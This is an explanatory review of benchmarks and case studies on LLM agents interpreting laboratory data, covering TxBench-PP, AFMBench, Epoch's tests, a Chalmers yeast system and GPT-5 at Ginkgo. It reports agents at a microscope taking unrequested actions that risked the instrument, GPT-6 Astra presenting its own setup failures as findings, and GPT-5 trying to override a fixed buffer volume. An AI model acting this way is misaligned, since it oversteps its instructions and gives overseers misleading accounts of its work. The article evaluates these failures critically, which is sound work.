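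Multiple-choice questions also remove much of the need for interpretation. One published question shows a plot from quantitative PCR, which copies DNA in cycles and roughly doubles the amount each time. A sample that starts with more DNA needs fewer cycles to reach a set signal. The red curves reach it at about cycle 22 and the black curves at about cycle 28, so the red samples started with about 2⁶, or 64, times as much DNA. The options are 4, 8, 64 and 256 times, which correspond to gaps of 2, 3, 6 and 8 cycles. A model that misread the gap as 5 cycles would calculate 32 times, find no such option, and probably choose 64 as the nearest in cycles. In a report, the same model would write "32 times", half the correct value.

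The question also includes the assumption that the DNA doubles perfectly in every cycle. Someone writing a report would have to decide whether that assumption holds.

Another question shows cells that a laboratory wants to use as the inoculum for a fed-batch run. The correct option is that the culture is not ideal, given its rounded or detached cells, uneven density and dark clumps of debris. A model can choose this option by checking each listed feature against the picture. To write a report, it would have to detect the debris without a hint and identify it as relevant.

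It is unclear which of these skills the fermentation question requires, because the fed-batch profile is not among the three image questions the team has published. The team keeps most of its questions private so that they don't end up in training data. The published scores cover all ten questions together, so they do not show how well any model read that profile.

Grading free text is much harder than grading a multiple-choice answer. After each answer, the models had to explain all four options, and software scored how similar in meaning their explanations were to those of experts. Ye and colleagues warn that this measure is largely insensitive to the size of a number or the direction of an effect. "The new medium raised biomass by 8%" and "the new medium lowered biomass by 80%" could therefore receive similar scores. Abstracts of different papers on the same research question had an average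 similarity of 0.43 on this measure, while the best models' summaries of papers scored up to 0.72. A high score shows mainly that a text covers the right subject. Experts still have to read each report to judge whether its statements are true.

### Faulty questions and shared errors

BioEVAL's larger set of 380 text questions shows that an answer key can also be wrong. After testing 21 models, the team selected the 20 questions that the fewest models answered correctly and 20 that every model answered correctly. It mixed them and asked experts from the participating groups to review them without knowing how the models had done.

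The experts flagged 21 of the 40 questions, 19 for revision and two for removal. Of the flagged questions, 16 came from the hardest 20 and five from the easiest 20. The team chose the 40 questions for their extreme results, so the proportion flagged is not an error rate for the whole set. For many of the hard questions, the experts blamed ambiguous wording or found more than one defensible answer. Faults in the questions therefore explain part of what looked like a weakness in nearly all the models.

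The team removed the 21 questions and recalculated the scores on the remaining 359. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 90%. The correction also raised the average score, because hardly any model had answered the 16 hard questions correctly.

Most models did worse on questions about designing, analyzing or troubleshooting experiments than on questions about established concepts. A high overall score can therefore overstate how well a model would do with laboratory results.

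The models also tended to miss the same questions. Ye and colleagues measured how often pairs of models were both right or both wrong, beyond what chance would produce. The five most accurate models showed substantial agreement with one another, so a majority vote among the top three scored no higher than the best model alone. One leading model's approval of another's interpretation is therefore weaker evidence than an independent opinion. They recorded only whether each answer was right or wrong, so the analysis does not show how often two models chose the same wrong answer. It also covered text questions rather than data files.

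### Drug-discovery decisions from data files

Agents in a laboratory have to find the answer in the data, with no options to choose from. *TxBench-PP* (Le, Ramasamy and colleagues, 2026), which the company LatchBio published in June 2026, tests this in preclinical pharmacology, the study of possible drugs before trials in people. Its 100 tasks are based on data from real assays, which are laboratory tests of what a compound does. The agent receives the files, the information needed to read them and a coding environment, and usually has to choose its own method.

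One task asks which of eight compounds, if any, a drug programme should take forward. The compounds have code names, so the agent cannot rely on what it has read about them. To reach the right answer, it has to combine four kinds of evidence:

1. In the primary screen, the agent looks for compounds that act on organoids, which are small tissue-like structures grown from cells.
2. From an image, it judges whether a compound stops the cells from multiplying, which is the desired effect.
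3. From a toxicity test, it works out whether the margin between a useful and a harmful dose is wide enough.
4. From data on how the body absorbs and removes each compound, it checks whether enough of the drug would reach its target.

Only one compound meets all the criteria. The agent submits its decision in a fixed format, and a program compares it with the answer key. Agents made the right decision in 82% of runs.

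In a related task, no compound is acceptable, because none is active while sparing healthy tissue. Only 36% of runs reached that conclusion. In the others, agents advanced a compound because it was active or because it harmed tumour tissue more than healthy tissue. The second reason can mislead, since a compound three times as toxic to a tumour as to healthy tissue may still do unacceptable damage to the healthy tissue.

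### Scores and repeatability

Le and colleagues ran 11 models, each in one or two harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and passes the results back to it. Each of the 16 combinations of model and harness attempted every task three times, for 4,800 runs in total. The program gave no partial credit, so a run passed only if it met every requirement in the answer key.

Claude Opus 4.8 did best, passing 59.3% of its runs in a harness called Pi, with a 95% confidence interval of 51.1–67.6%. GPT-5.5 passed 55.3% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 51.3% in the same harness, so the intervals overlap. Grok 4.3 scored lowest, at 18.3%.

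Across three attempts at each task, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 41 tasks every time, failed 28 every time, and had mixed results on the other 31. A laboratory that ran the analysis once could not tell which group its task belonged to. Repeating the analysis would expose some of the unstable answers, but an agent can also be wrong every time.

These scores are not error rates for routine laboratory work. Le and colleagues designed many tasks to catch models that rely on memorised facts, which makes the test harder than interpreting routine data. They also removed tasks in which reasonable methods gave conflicting answers, as often happens with real data. Neither TxBench-PP nor BioEVAL includes scores from human scientists, so it is unknown how many of these tasks a trained pharmacologist would get wrong. TxBench-PP predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the leading models of late 2026.

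### What went wrong in the failed runs

Le and colleagues reviewed 1,834 failed runs by hand. In 67% of them, the agent examined the data and carried out a plausible analysis but reached the wrong conclusion. In another 12%, it found the right answer but later abandoned it.

The table shows each type of scientific error as a share of the failures to which the reviewers could assign a type. The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

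| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong method | 40% | In a gene-editing screen, the agent kept guide molecules that matched several places in the genome, which filled the list of essential genes with false entries |
| Wrong cutoff | 31% | The agent kept all 33 proteins with any measured binding to a compound, although only eight bound strongly |
| Misread image | 10% | The agent counted debris from dead cells as living organoids |
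| Prior knowledge over data | 10% | The agent calculated the strongest association in the data, then reported a better-known one from textbooks |
| Overstated result | 10% | The agent reported that tumours had shrunk, although measurements of individual animals showed only that growth had stopped |

The textbook error resembles the claim about acetate in the fermentation example, where a familiar explanation replaced one that fitted the data better. A reviewer could catch the textbook error by checking the agent's calculations, which contained the correct result, but someone who read only the final report would see a well-known and believable association.

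In the binding example, the agent's cutoff was too lenient. In another task, agents invented a cutoff that was too strict and discarded proteins that the compound did bind. Only 21% of runs passed that task. Telling agents to be more cautious would therefore fix some of these errors and make others worse. A laboratory can avoid the problem more reliably by setting the cutoff before the analysis and writing it into the prompt.

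Agents made some errors because they did not understand what a sample was for. In one screen, agents had to identify faulty wells, but they excluded many positive controls. These wells contain a substance known to kill cells, so their readings are supposed to look extreme. Only 18% of runs passed. No run passed a task on finding new cancer uses for existing drugs. The aim was to find drugs that kill selectively, but agents ranked the drugs by how many kinds of cell they killed.

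Agents did better on tasks with a single answer than on tasks that required a selection. They passed an average of 57% of runs in four categories that usually ask for a calculated value, a yes-or-no decision or one item, and 24% in four that require choosing a defensible group from many candidates. Le and colleagues attribute the gap to scientific judgement, but strict grading may add to it. An agent that made each of eight independent choices with 90% accuracy would get all eight right 43% of the time.

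A good overall score did not guarantee good decisions either. Six tasks required a programme decision, such as whether to advance a compound, and had results for all 11 models in the same harness. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first overall but last on these six tasks, with 4 of 18 runs correct, while GPT-5.5 passed 15 of 18. Across all the models, the two rankings were almost unrelated (correlation 0.08). Six tasks are too few to establish which model makes the best decisions, but they do show that a laboratory should test a model on the kind of decision the laboratory makes instead of relying on a general score.

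The harness, the software that runs the model, also affected the results. Le and colleagues found that the same Claude models scored 4.4 percentage points higher in Pi than in Claude Code, and the same GPT models scored 5.5 points higher in Pi than in OpenAI Codex. Moving from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 in Pi raised the score by 4.6 points, so changing the harness can matter as much as changing the model. One cause was that Codex never displayed figures to the model, which put it at a disadvantage in tasks that depended on images. A laboratory that has validated a model in one harness should therefore check it again before moving to another.

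Longer analyses were not reliably better. In failed runs in Pi, Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 55 steps and Claude Opus 4.8 about 18. Even when the log is long, a reviewer still has to check whether the work was right.

### Agents at an atomic force microscope

The experiments in TxBench-PP were already finished, but in *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) let agents run a real atomic force microscope and analyse its measurements. The microscope moves a very fine tip, mounted on a small flexible beam called a cantilever, across a surface and records the surface's height and other properties, such as friction.

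The researchers built a system in which a language model passes each request to one of two agents. One controls the microscope and the other processes the data. Their test, AFMBench, has 100 tasks, and each model attempted every task three times. The four models date from 2024 and are GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Newer models write much better code, so the error rates are now mainly of historical interest.

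GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 88.3% of tasks that required only the microscope's documentation, 56.7% of those that required only calculation, and 33.3% of those that required only analysis. Analysis was also the weak point in the virtual-instrument tests by Cai and colleagues in 2026.

Knowledge of materials science did not make a model good at operating the microscope. Claude models had beaten the others in earlier question-and-answer tests on materials science. On AFMBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 85.3% on documentation, nearly matching GPT-4o, but did notably worse on the rest. It failed in 51.6% of attempts, compared with 29% for GPT-4o. The largest cause was poor coordination, with Claude sending the job to the wrong agent in 28.3% of attempts, for example by giving an experiment to the agent that processes data.

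Mandal and colleagues repeated the Claude test with different connecting software and got consistent results, which suggests that the original software was not to blame. A comparison of four models can show that a good knowledge score does not guarantee good laboratory work, but it cannot measure how closely the two are related.

The agents sometimes did things nobody had asked for, which the researchers call "sleepwalking". When GPT-4o was told only to change the cantilever, it also moved the tip, which could have damaged the instrument. When it was told to take an image and calculate friction, it also carried out extra actions. GPT-4o failed to follow instructions in 5.7% of its attempts, and other models showed the same tendency.

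Sometimes the final result was still correct, so a reviewer who read only the report would have no reason to suspect a problem. The reviewer would need the command log to discover that the agent had done something else to the sample or the instrument.

To reduce the danger, the researchers withheld from the agent the documentation for sensitive operations such as laser alignment and factory calibration, and left those to trained people. They considered requiring human approval for risky actions but decided against it because waiting would slow the system down. Restricting access can prevent some harmful actions, but it is not a check on whether the agent has interpreted the data correctly.

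The system also completed some demanding experiments. In one, it measured friction at six settings and plotted the results without further help. In another, it found a flake of graphene, a material made of single layers of carbon atoms, and estimated its number of layers from its height. It also examined a dent in a piece of glass and concluded that a pyramid-shaped Vickers tip had most likely made it. These demonstrations had no measured success rate, so they show only that a 2024 model could sometimes interpret such data correctly.

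### The newest models on research work

The closest evidence on the leading models of late 2026 comes from tests that use no laboratory data. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on tasks its own staff do, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. People grade the results against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

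*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models had met this standard. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

The leaders in an earlier round of the same test, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one case, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other language models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. An agent in the enzyme experiment would make the same mistake if it forgot to add enzyme to some wells and reported that the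 new buffer had stopped the reaction.

The models did better on clearly defined tasks, including coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. Epoch removed one basic charting task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. But Hong and colleagues point out that a score of 65% does not mean 65% of the work is finished. If an employee had submitted any of the remaining tasks, Epoch would have rejected or returned it, and someone would still have had to find and correct each mistake.

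## Yeast growth experiments at Chalmers University

A laboratory can avoid some interpretation errors by giving the language model less to interpret. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower et al., 2026) describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that studies how nutrients change the growth of baker's yeast under chemical stress. Logical rules supply the hypotheses, GPT-4o plans the experiments, robots carry out most of the work, and fixed scripts calculate the statistics.

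The abstract highlights two findings. The amino acid glutamate made yeast more sensitive to spermine, a small molecule found in most living cells, and another amino acid, aminoadipate, partly protected yeast from formic acid.

### From known facts to an experiment

The team collected about 60,000 facts about yeast from public databases, such as which chemicals a strain resists when it lacks a certain gene. A program then used inductive logic programming to find recurring patterns in these facts and write each one as a logical rule. One rule picks out strains that are unusually sensitive to lithium chloride.

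Next, a statistical model compared the rules with measured amino acid levels in 4,678 strains, each lacking one gene. Strains that fit the lithium rule tended to contain less arginine. This step produced 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids, each linking a higher or lower level of one amino acid inside the cell to a particular trait.

The system predicted that extra arginine would protect yeast from lithium because low arginine was linked to lithium sensitivity. In the experiment, arginine gave little protection. The link did not establish what adding arginine would do, since a shortage can weaken cells even if a surplus does not strengthen them.

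The team recorded the hypotheses in a controlled vocabulary, a fixed list of terms with agreed meanings. Public vocabularies already covered chemicals and yeast traits, but the trait vocabulary had terms only for comparing a mutant with the normal strain, so the team added terms for comparing any two states of a cell. In a recorded hypothesis, one state (such as less arginine inside the cell) implies another (such as more resistance to caffeine).

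This format leaves little room for vague explanations. *Knowledge models and inference frameworks for scientific discovery* (Gower, 2026) includes a plain-English version of the caffeine hypothesis, which attributes the resistance to "altered metabolic pathways that enhance stress response mechanisms". Almost any result would fit that phrase. The diagram of the formal record shows only the two states and the direction of each change, which an experiment can test.

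The system chooses a hypothesis and a negative control before GPT-4o is used. The control is an amino acid that the statistical model did not link to the same trait. One GPT-4o agent explains the hypothesis and drafts several experimental plans, and another picks the best. After a person checks that plan for safety, a third agent converts it into a structured file. The system checks the file against the hypothesis and the laboratory's limits, and regenerates it up to three times if a check fails.

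People also set the scope of the research, prepared stock solutions and reference samples, carried some plates between machines, and copied files between computers that were not on a network.

### How the scripts analysed growth

Each hypothesis had its own plate, with up to ten replicates of each condition. The yeast grew for 20 hours while a plate reader recorded its optical density. A mass spectrometer then measured amino acids and other small molecules from inside the cells, a method called metabolomics.

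A script removed outlying wells, subtracted the background, smoothed the growth curves and calculated the area under each curve (AUC). Unlike the growth rate in the fermentation example, the AUC combines the initial delay, the speed of growth and the final density in one number, so it doesn't show which of them changed. The script then fitted a model that can be written like this:

ln(AUC) = a + b·S + c·D + d·S·D

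S is 1 for wells with the stressor, such as spermine, and 0 for the others. D is the dose of the added amino acid in millimoles per litre (mM). The coefficients b and c describe the separate effects of the stressor and the amino acid. The interaction, d, describes how far the combination departs from those effects. The script resampled the data 5,000 times to estimate the uncertainty. GPT-4o had no described role in these calculations.

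### When a combination is synergistic

Two treatments are synergistic when their combined effect is larger than their separate effects would lead one to expect. Bliss independence is a common way to calculate that expectation. It multiplies the relative growth under each treatment:

expected growth with A and B = growth with A × growth with B

Suppose treatment A leaves 80% of normal growth and treatment B leaves 50%. The expected growth with both is 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%. If the laboratory measures 40%, the combination reduces growth more than either treatment alone, but there is no synergy. It would be wrong to report that "growth was lowest with both treatments, so they act synergistically." Growth of 45% would also be the lowest of the three values, but it is higher than expected, which pharmacologists call antagonism. Only growth further below 40% than chance variation could explain would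 support a claim of synergy.

The interaction term in the Chalmers model tests for this. Adding logarithms multiplies the original values, so when d is zero the model predicts exactly the Bliss product.

Arginine and caffeine gave the clearest result. Caffeine alone reduced the AUC by 53.4%, leaving 46.6%. Arginine alone reduced it by 2.5% per mM, leaving about 88% at 5 mM. Without an interaction, expected growth with both would be 41%. The interaction lowered growth by a further 19.0% per mM, bringing the model's estimate to about 14%. The probability of an interaction at least this large by chance alone (the p-value) was below 0.001.

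The answer can also depend on how a laboratory measures growth. Suppose A lowers the growth rate from 0.50 to 0.40 per hour, B lowers it to 0.25, and both together lower it to 0.20. These rates fit Bliss independence exactly. After ten hours of exponential growth, however, the biomass relative to an untreated culture is 37% with A, 8.2% with B and 5.0% with both. The same cultures now look antagonistic, because 5.0% is higher than the 3.0% expected from multiplying the two single-treatment values. A claim of synergy should therefore state the measure of growth as well as the formula.

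### Glutamate with spermine

*Automating Hypothesis Generation and Testing* (Brunnsåker, 2025) reports doses of 1 mM spermine with 5 or 10 mM glutamate. Glutamate alone had no significant effect on growth, but its interaction with spermine was −4.6% per mM (p < 0.01). At 10 mM, this compounds to about 38% less growth than Bliss independence predicts. Alanine, the negative control, made the yeast more resistant to spermine (+45.5% at 10 mM, p < 0.05), so the harm was not a general effect of adding an amino acid.

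The hypothesis also included a mechanism, in which glutamate would build up inside the cells and make them more sensitive to spermine. Metabolomics showed no such build-up. Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest that a compound the cells make from glutamate may be responsible, but the experiment did not identify one. The data support the claim that glutamate in the medium made spermine more harmful, but not that it did so by building up inside the cells.

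The description of this result changed between versions. *Self-driven Biological Discovery through Automated Hypothesis Generation and Experimental Validation*, apparently an earlier version of the preprint, refers to "antagonistic effects between glutamate and spermine". The abstract of the later-titled preprint, *Agentic AI Integrated with Scientific Knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2025), reports "synergistic growth inhibition". The journal abstract by Brunnsåker and colleagues has only "growth inhibition". The journal article still uses "synergistic" in its introduction but uses "sensitized" in its results section. It does not mention the change between versions.

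The abstracts also differ in their last sentence. In the preprint, the work "enables" a more reliable discovery process, and in the journal version it "demonstrates the potential" for a reliable one.

"Synergistic" fits the reported interaction under the Bliss formula, because growth with both compounds was lower than the product of the relative growth values for each compound alone. "Sensitized" is clearer, since glutamate alone did not inhibit growth and a reader could take "synergistic inhibition" to mean that both compounds did. In pharmacology, "antagonistic" would mean the opposite of the reported result.

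### Aminoadipate with formic acid

The aminoadipate hypothesis came from a failed prediction. The system had predicted that glutamate would make formic acid more harmful, but the yeast grew better than expected (+9.5% per mM, p < 0.001). The team then used a regression to find which compounds inside the cells best predicted growth under formic acid. Aminoadipate ranked highest among the compounds the laboratory had available. In the follow-up experiment with 10 mM formic acid, aminoadipate showed an interaction of +7% per mM (p < 0.05).

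Brunnsåker and colleagues call this a partial rescue, but a positive interaction means only that the combination was less harmful than the Bliss product. Aminoadipate was highly toxic, and if it reduced growth by more than about 6.5% per mM on its own, the stressed yeast would still have grown less with it than without it, because 0.935 × 1.07 is about 1. The article's main text does not give a figure for this effect and refers readers to the supplement for the full coefficients. A report that claims a rescue should directly compare stressed cells with and without aminoadipate.

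The team also warns that the high toxicity of both compounds may have distorted the result through saturation. For example, if each compound alone left 10% of normal growth, the expected growth with both would be 1%. If the plate reader could not distinguish growth levels below 2%, yeast exposed to both compounds would appear to grow twice as well as expected.

It is also unclear whether aminoadipate accumulated in the cells. The hypothesis predicted an increase, but the article's summary table lists a decrease, which the text does not discuss. The decrease could be a misprint, because the table conflicts with the text on other results. For glutamate with formic acid, the table shows a negative effect where the text reports a positive one. For glutamine, it lists an increase inside the cells that the text describes as not significant.

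The article is also inconsistent about which experiment led to the aminoadipate hypothesis. In the text, it is the experiment with glutamate and formic acid, but in the table and a figure caption, it is the one with glutamine and acetic acid. Only the first is consistent with the regression, which used cells treated with formic acid. The team's database may well contain the correct link, but a mistake can still enter the written report.

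### Nine hypotheses

The article covers nine hypotheses, several of which failed. The percentages below are interactions, which measure how far growth departed from the Bliss expectation.

| Added compound and stressor | Predicted effect on resistance | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Arginine, caffeine | Lower | Lower (−19.0% per mM) |
| Glutamate, spermine | Lower | Lower (−4.6% per mM) |
| Aminoadipate, formic acid | Higher | Higher (+7% per mM) |
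| Glutamate, formic acid | Lower | Higher (+9.5% per mM) |
| Glutamine, acetic acid | Higher | Lower (−4.3% per mM) |
| Lysine, concentrated sugar | Lower | Higher (+8.9% per mM) |
| Arginine, lithium | Higher | No clear effect |
| Proline, lactic acid | Higher | No clear effect |
| Proline, formic acid | Lower | No clear effect |

Three predictions had the right direction, three had the wrong one, and three were inconclusive. Among the three successes, only arginine also built up inside the cells as predicted.

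The evidence is weaker for aminoadipate than for arginine. Eight of the nine hypotheses had their own experiment, and the methods section mentions no correction for testing several hypotheses. If none of the eight interactions were real, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would still be about one in three. The replicates for each hypothesis also shared a plate, so they measure variation between wells but not between days. The article reports no repeat of either main finding on another day.

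### What the records can catch

The structured plan prevents some data-handling errors. The same file supplies the robots' instructions and the concentrations for the analysis, so nobody has to retype a dose and risk entering 10 mM as 1 mM. Standard names for chemicals also make earlier results easier to find. The team tested the hypothesis about proline and formic acid without a new experiment, because proline had already been used as the negative control for aminoadipate. The existing data showed no loss of resistance.

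In trials with more complicated hypotheses that combined several conditions, the language models confused the direction of effects and misunderstood how the conditions fitted together. The article gives no error rate for this. Because "increased" and "decreased" are both valid terms, a record can have the correct format and still give the wrong direction, and the vocabulary alone is not enough to detect the error.

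Gower argues that hallucination may not matter much when a model helps to choose experiments, because the data will show whether the hypothesis is right. This is reasonable for a prediction about growth, although a bad prediction still wastes an experiment. But such testing does not protect against a false explanation of correct data, as in the enzyme example. Brunnsåker is more cautious and warns that the models may misinterpret context or propose infeasible experiments, so their output needs careful validation and often human oversight.

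The study did not measure how accurately GPT-4o interprets results. GPT-4o explained the hypotheses before the experiments, and the article reports no expert scores for those explanations. The nine outcomes mainly test the hypotheses, which came from the logical rules and regressions. Brunnsåker and colleagues also report no comparison with a version of the system without the rules, so the size of any gain in reliability is unknown. The database keeps every prompt and response, so experts could grade GPT-4o's explanations later.

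## GPT-5 in Ginkgo's automated protein-synthesis laboratory

The Chalmers system analysed its data with fixed scripts. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks gave a language model much more of the work. In an experiment they published in February 2026, GPT-5 designed biochemical reactions, robots in Ginkgo's Boston laboratory ran them, and GPT-5 analysed the results and planned the next batch. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that this cut the cost of making a test protein by 40% compared with the best published result. All the authors are current or former employees of the two companies, which also paid for the study.

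The robots measured the protein directly, so the saving doesn't depend on GPT-5's explanations being right. It is harder to tell how much of the saving came from GPT-5's reasoning.

### How the laboratory worked

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells. Technicians break open bacteria, in this case *E. coli*, and keep the lysate, the liquid that contains the machinery for building proteins. They add DNA encoding the desired protein, along with amino acids, salts, an energy source and other reagents. The ingredients interact, so the best recipe is hard to predict. The test protein, superfolder green fluorescent protein (sfGFP), glows green. A plate reader measures the brightness, and software converts it to a titre, the amount of protein per litre.

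GPT-5 designed whole 384-well plates, with 20 µL of reaction in each well. Each plate held 78 recipes with four replicates each, plus controls and known amounts of purified sfGFP. Robots dispensed the ingredients, incubated the plate and measured it. GPT-5 then received the titres and wrote a notebook entry with its analysis, hypotheses and reasons for the next design. People wrote the robots' protocols, prepared the reagents, and loaded and unloaded the machines.

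The experiment had six rounds, which Smith and colleagues number from 0 to 5.

| Step | Plates | Recipes | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 began without any data; staff improved the reagent stocks |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | GPT-5 used the results of Step 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Staff added reagents that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | New DNA and lysate, internet access, a computer, a key preprint and more laboratory records |
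| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Much the same set-up as Step 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | The team used a rubric written by experts to select designs |

The plates add up to 480, the total that Smith and colleagues give for the six rounds, but their discussion section reports "over 580" plates and 36,000 recipes. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives these larger numbers for the six rounds. Neither account explains the difference. The extra 100 or so plates would have held about 65 recipes each, close to the six-round average of 62, so the larger totals probably include similar plates that the team ran outside the six rounds.

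A smaller problem is that the recipe counts for the six rounds add up to 28,008, but the total in the paper is 29,527. Recipes repeated across rounds can't explain the difference, because counting each of them only once would make the total smaller than the sum.

Accounts also differ on how long the project took. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* gives two months for all 36,000 recipes. Smith and colleagues report that the work took six months, of which Steps 3 to 5 took two.

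### What the software checked

Before a plate could run, software checked GPT-5's design against a schema, a formal description of a valid plate. Ginkgo's staff wrote the schema with Pydantic, a Python library for checking data. The schema covered plate layout, controls, the number of replicates, reagent availability and permitted volumes. GPT-5 produced twice as many designs as the laboratory needed because some failed these checks.

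Ginkgo Bioworks' public code, *Ginkgo and OpenAI Cell Free Protein Synthesis (CFPS) automation interface*, includes an example reaction with 17 ingredient volumes. They add up to 11 µL (11,000 nL), exactly the space left in a 20 µL reaction after the robots add 5 µL of lysate, 2 µL of DNA solution and 2 µL of base buffer. A program can check this total using only arithmetic. This kind of check cannot reject a false hypothesis or explanation, because the example has no field for either.

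Smith and colleagues call hallucinations "quite rare", based on finding only two flawed designs among the 480 plates. In one, GPT-5 tried to override the fixed volume of base buffer to make room for other reagents, which overfilled the wells. The team then changed the schema to prevent this. Scientific American describes what may be the same incident, in which GPT-5 set the volume of water to a negative number and technicians ran the plate anyway at a slightly larger total volume.

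In the other flawed design, GPT-5's code converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand. The resulting recipes contained only glucose and ribose, and the reactions made no protein. The robots ran this plate without difficulty, although it could not have worked.

Two plates in 480 is a rate of 0.4%, but it counts only serious design faults that someone noticed after the run. It leaves out designs that the schema rejected and any false statements in the notebook. Smith and colleagues report no error rate for the notebook.

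To judge the quality of the designs in Steps 0 to 2, the team had a second LLM act as a principal investigator. It criticised each design and its justification, and the team used its scores to choose plates. The best recipes came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and costs kept falling in Steps 3 and 4, when the team chose among valid designs at random. No round compared the selection methods side by side, so the scores may have helped, but there is no clear evidence that they did.

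### The cost and the yield

The cheapest recipe made sfGFP for $422 per gram with a titre of 3.04 g/L, compared with $698 per gram and 2.39 g/L for the earlier record. The earlier figures come from a 2025 preprint by Olsen and colleagues, from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University. Smith and colleagues used the same prices for lysate, DNA and reagents where Olsen's group listed them, so the costs are reasonably comparable.

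The titres are less comparable because Smith and colleagues took the older recipe's titre from the preprint and report no result for that recipe with Ginkgo's own lysate and DNA. Part of the 27% gain could therefore come from better materials or differences between the two laboratories. The fermentation example had the same problem when the new medium also started with more cells.

Lysate and DNA make up more than 90% of the cost of Olsen's recipe, so the cost per gram falls mainly when a reaction uses less of them or makes more protein from them. The new recipe did both. It contained 25% lysate instead of 30%, and 5 nM DNA instead of 8.7 nM. It cost about $1,283 per litre ($422 per gram × 3.04 grams per litre), compared with $1,676 for the old one.

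GPT-5 does not seem to have chosen the amounts of lysate and DNA. The standard protocol set them, and the robots added the same volume of each to every well. Reagents cost $26 per gram of protein in the new recipe and $60 in the old one. Subtracting reagents from the total leaves lysate and DNA costs of about $1,204 per litre in the new recipe and $1,532 in the old one. Dividing the $328 difference by the titre of 3.04 g/L gives about $108 per gram, or 39% of the $276 saving. This split is rough because using less lysate can also lower the titre.

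The choice of vessel affected the titre much more than the choice among the best recipes did. The table shows the six recipes that Smith and colleagues list, with letters in place of their code numbers. The titres are means ± standard deviations.

| Recipe | Cost in tubes ($/g) | Titre in tubes (g/L) | In 96-well plates (g/L) | In 384-well plates (g/L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsen and colleagues | 698 | 2.39 ± 0.28 | – | About 0.25 |
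| A | 422 | 3.04 ± 0.30 | 0.66 ± 0.12 | 0.29 ± 0.01 |
| B | 425 | 3.01 ± 0.27 | 0.86 ± 0.24 | 0.33 ± 0.05 |
| C | 430 | 3.04 ± 0.18 | 1.52 ± 0.32 | 0.72 ± 0.38 |
| D | 446 | 2.92 ± 0.19 | 1.31 ± 0.33 | 0.49 ± 0.05 |
| E | 466 | 2.77 ± 0.19 | 1.28 ± 0.13 | 0.78 ± 0.58 |
| F | 470 | 2.75 ± 0.27 | 2.00 ± 0.49 | 0.53 ± 0.07 |

Recipe A made about ten times as much protein in a tube as in a 384-well plate. Smith and colleagues attribute such gaps mostly to oxygen. Reactions in their tubes have five times the surface area per unit volume of reactions in a 384-well plate, and staff also shook the tubes during incubation.

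The recipes' ranking also changed between tubes and plates. Recipe A was the cheapest in tubes but had the lowest titre of the six in both kinds of plate, while F was the best in 96-well plates and had the lowest titre in tubes. Some of the order is due to chance. In 384-well plates, for example, the titres of C and E varied too much between replicates to tell which was better. The costs of A, B and C are also too close to separate with four replicates each.

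A statement that GPT-5 "found the cheapest recipe" therefore needs to specify both the vessel and the protein. When Smith and colleagues tried recipe E on twelve other proteins, six were visible on a gel, and a more sensitive test detected nine. OpenAI lists the reliance on one protein among the study's limitations.

### What people changed between rounds

In its early notebook entries, GPT-5 criticised the variation between replicates, whose CVs exceeded 40% on some plates. Staff tested the reagent stocks by hand. They diluted some so that the dispenser, which moves tiny droplets with sound, could transfer them more accurately, and replaced or adjusted others that formed solid particles. The median CV per plate fell to 17%.

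This improvement made GPT-5's later conclusions more reliable. If one recipe is truly 20% better than another and each has four replicates, the better recipe will look worse about one time in four at a CV of 40%, and about one time in fifteen at 17%. GPT-5 noticed the problem in the data, but people with access to the bottles and the dispenser had to solve it.

After Step 2, staff switched to a different plasmid (a small ring of DNA that carries the gene) and improved how they made the lysate. In Step 3, they gave GPT-5 internet access, a computer, data-analysis software and the preprint by Olsen and colleagues. They also sent it more laboratory records, including control results, reagent lot numbers, dispensing errors and actual incubation times.

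Incubation times varied between plates. The usual time was 20 hours, but plates sometimes stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy, and some spent 6 hours on a shaker instead. A model that compares plates without knowing their incubation times could mistake the effect of a longer incubation for the effect of a better recipe.

Titres rose and costs fell sharply in Step 3. Because several changes were made at once, including the new DNA, the new lysate and the preprint, nobody can say how much each contributed. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* makes the same point about the DNA and lysate. Rerunning a few Step 2 recipes with the new DNA and lysate would have shown how much those materials helped. To measure the preprint's effect, the team could have had GPT-5 design some plates with it and some without it.

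The improvement from Step 3 to Step 4 is better evidence that GPT-5 learned from its data, because the set-up stayed much the same. But Step 4 also tested about 1,000 more recipes, and the best result tends to improve with more attempts even without any learning. Smith and colleagues report no comparison with a conventional optimisation program using the same number of plates, which would have been a useful baseline.

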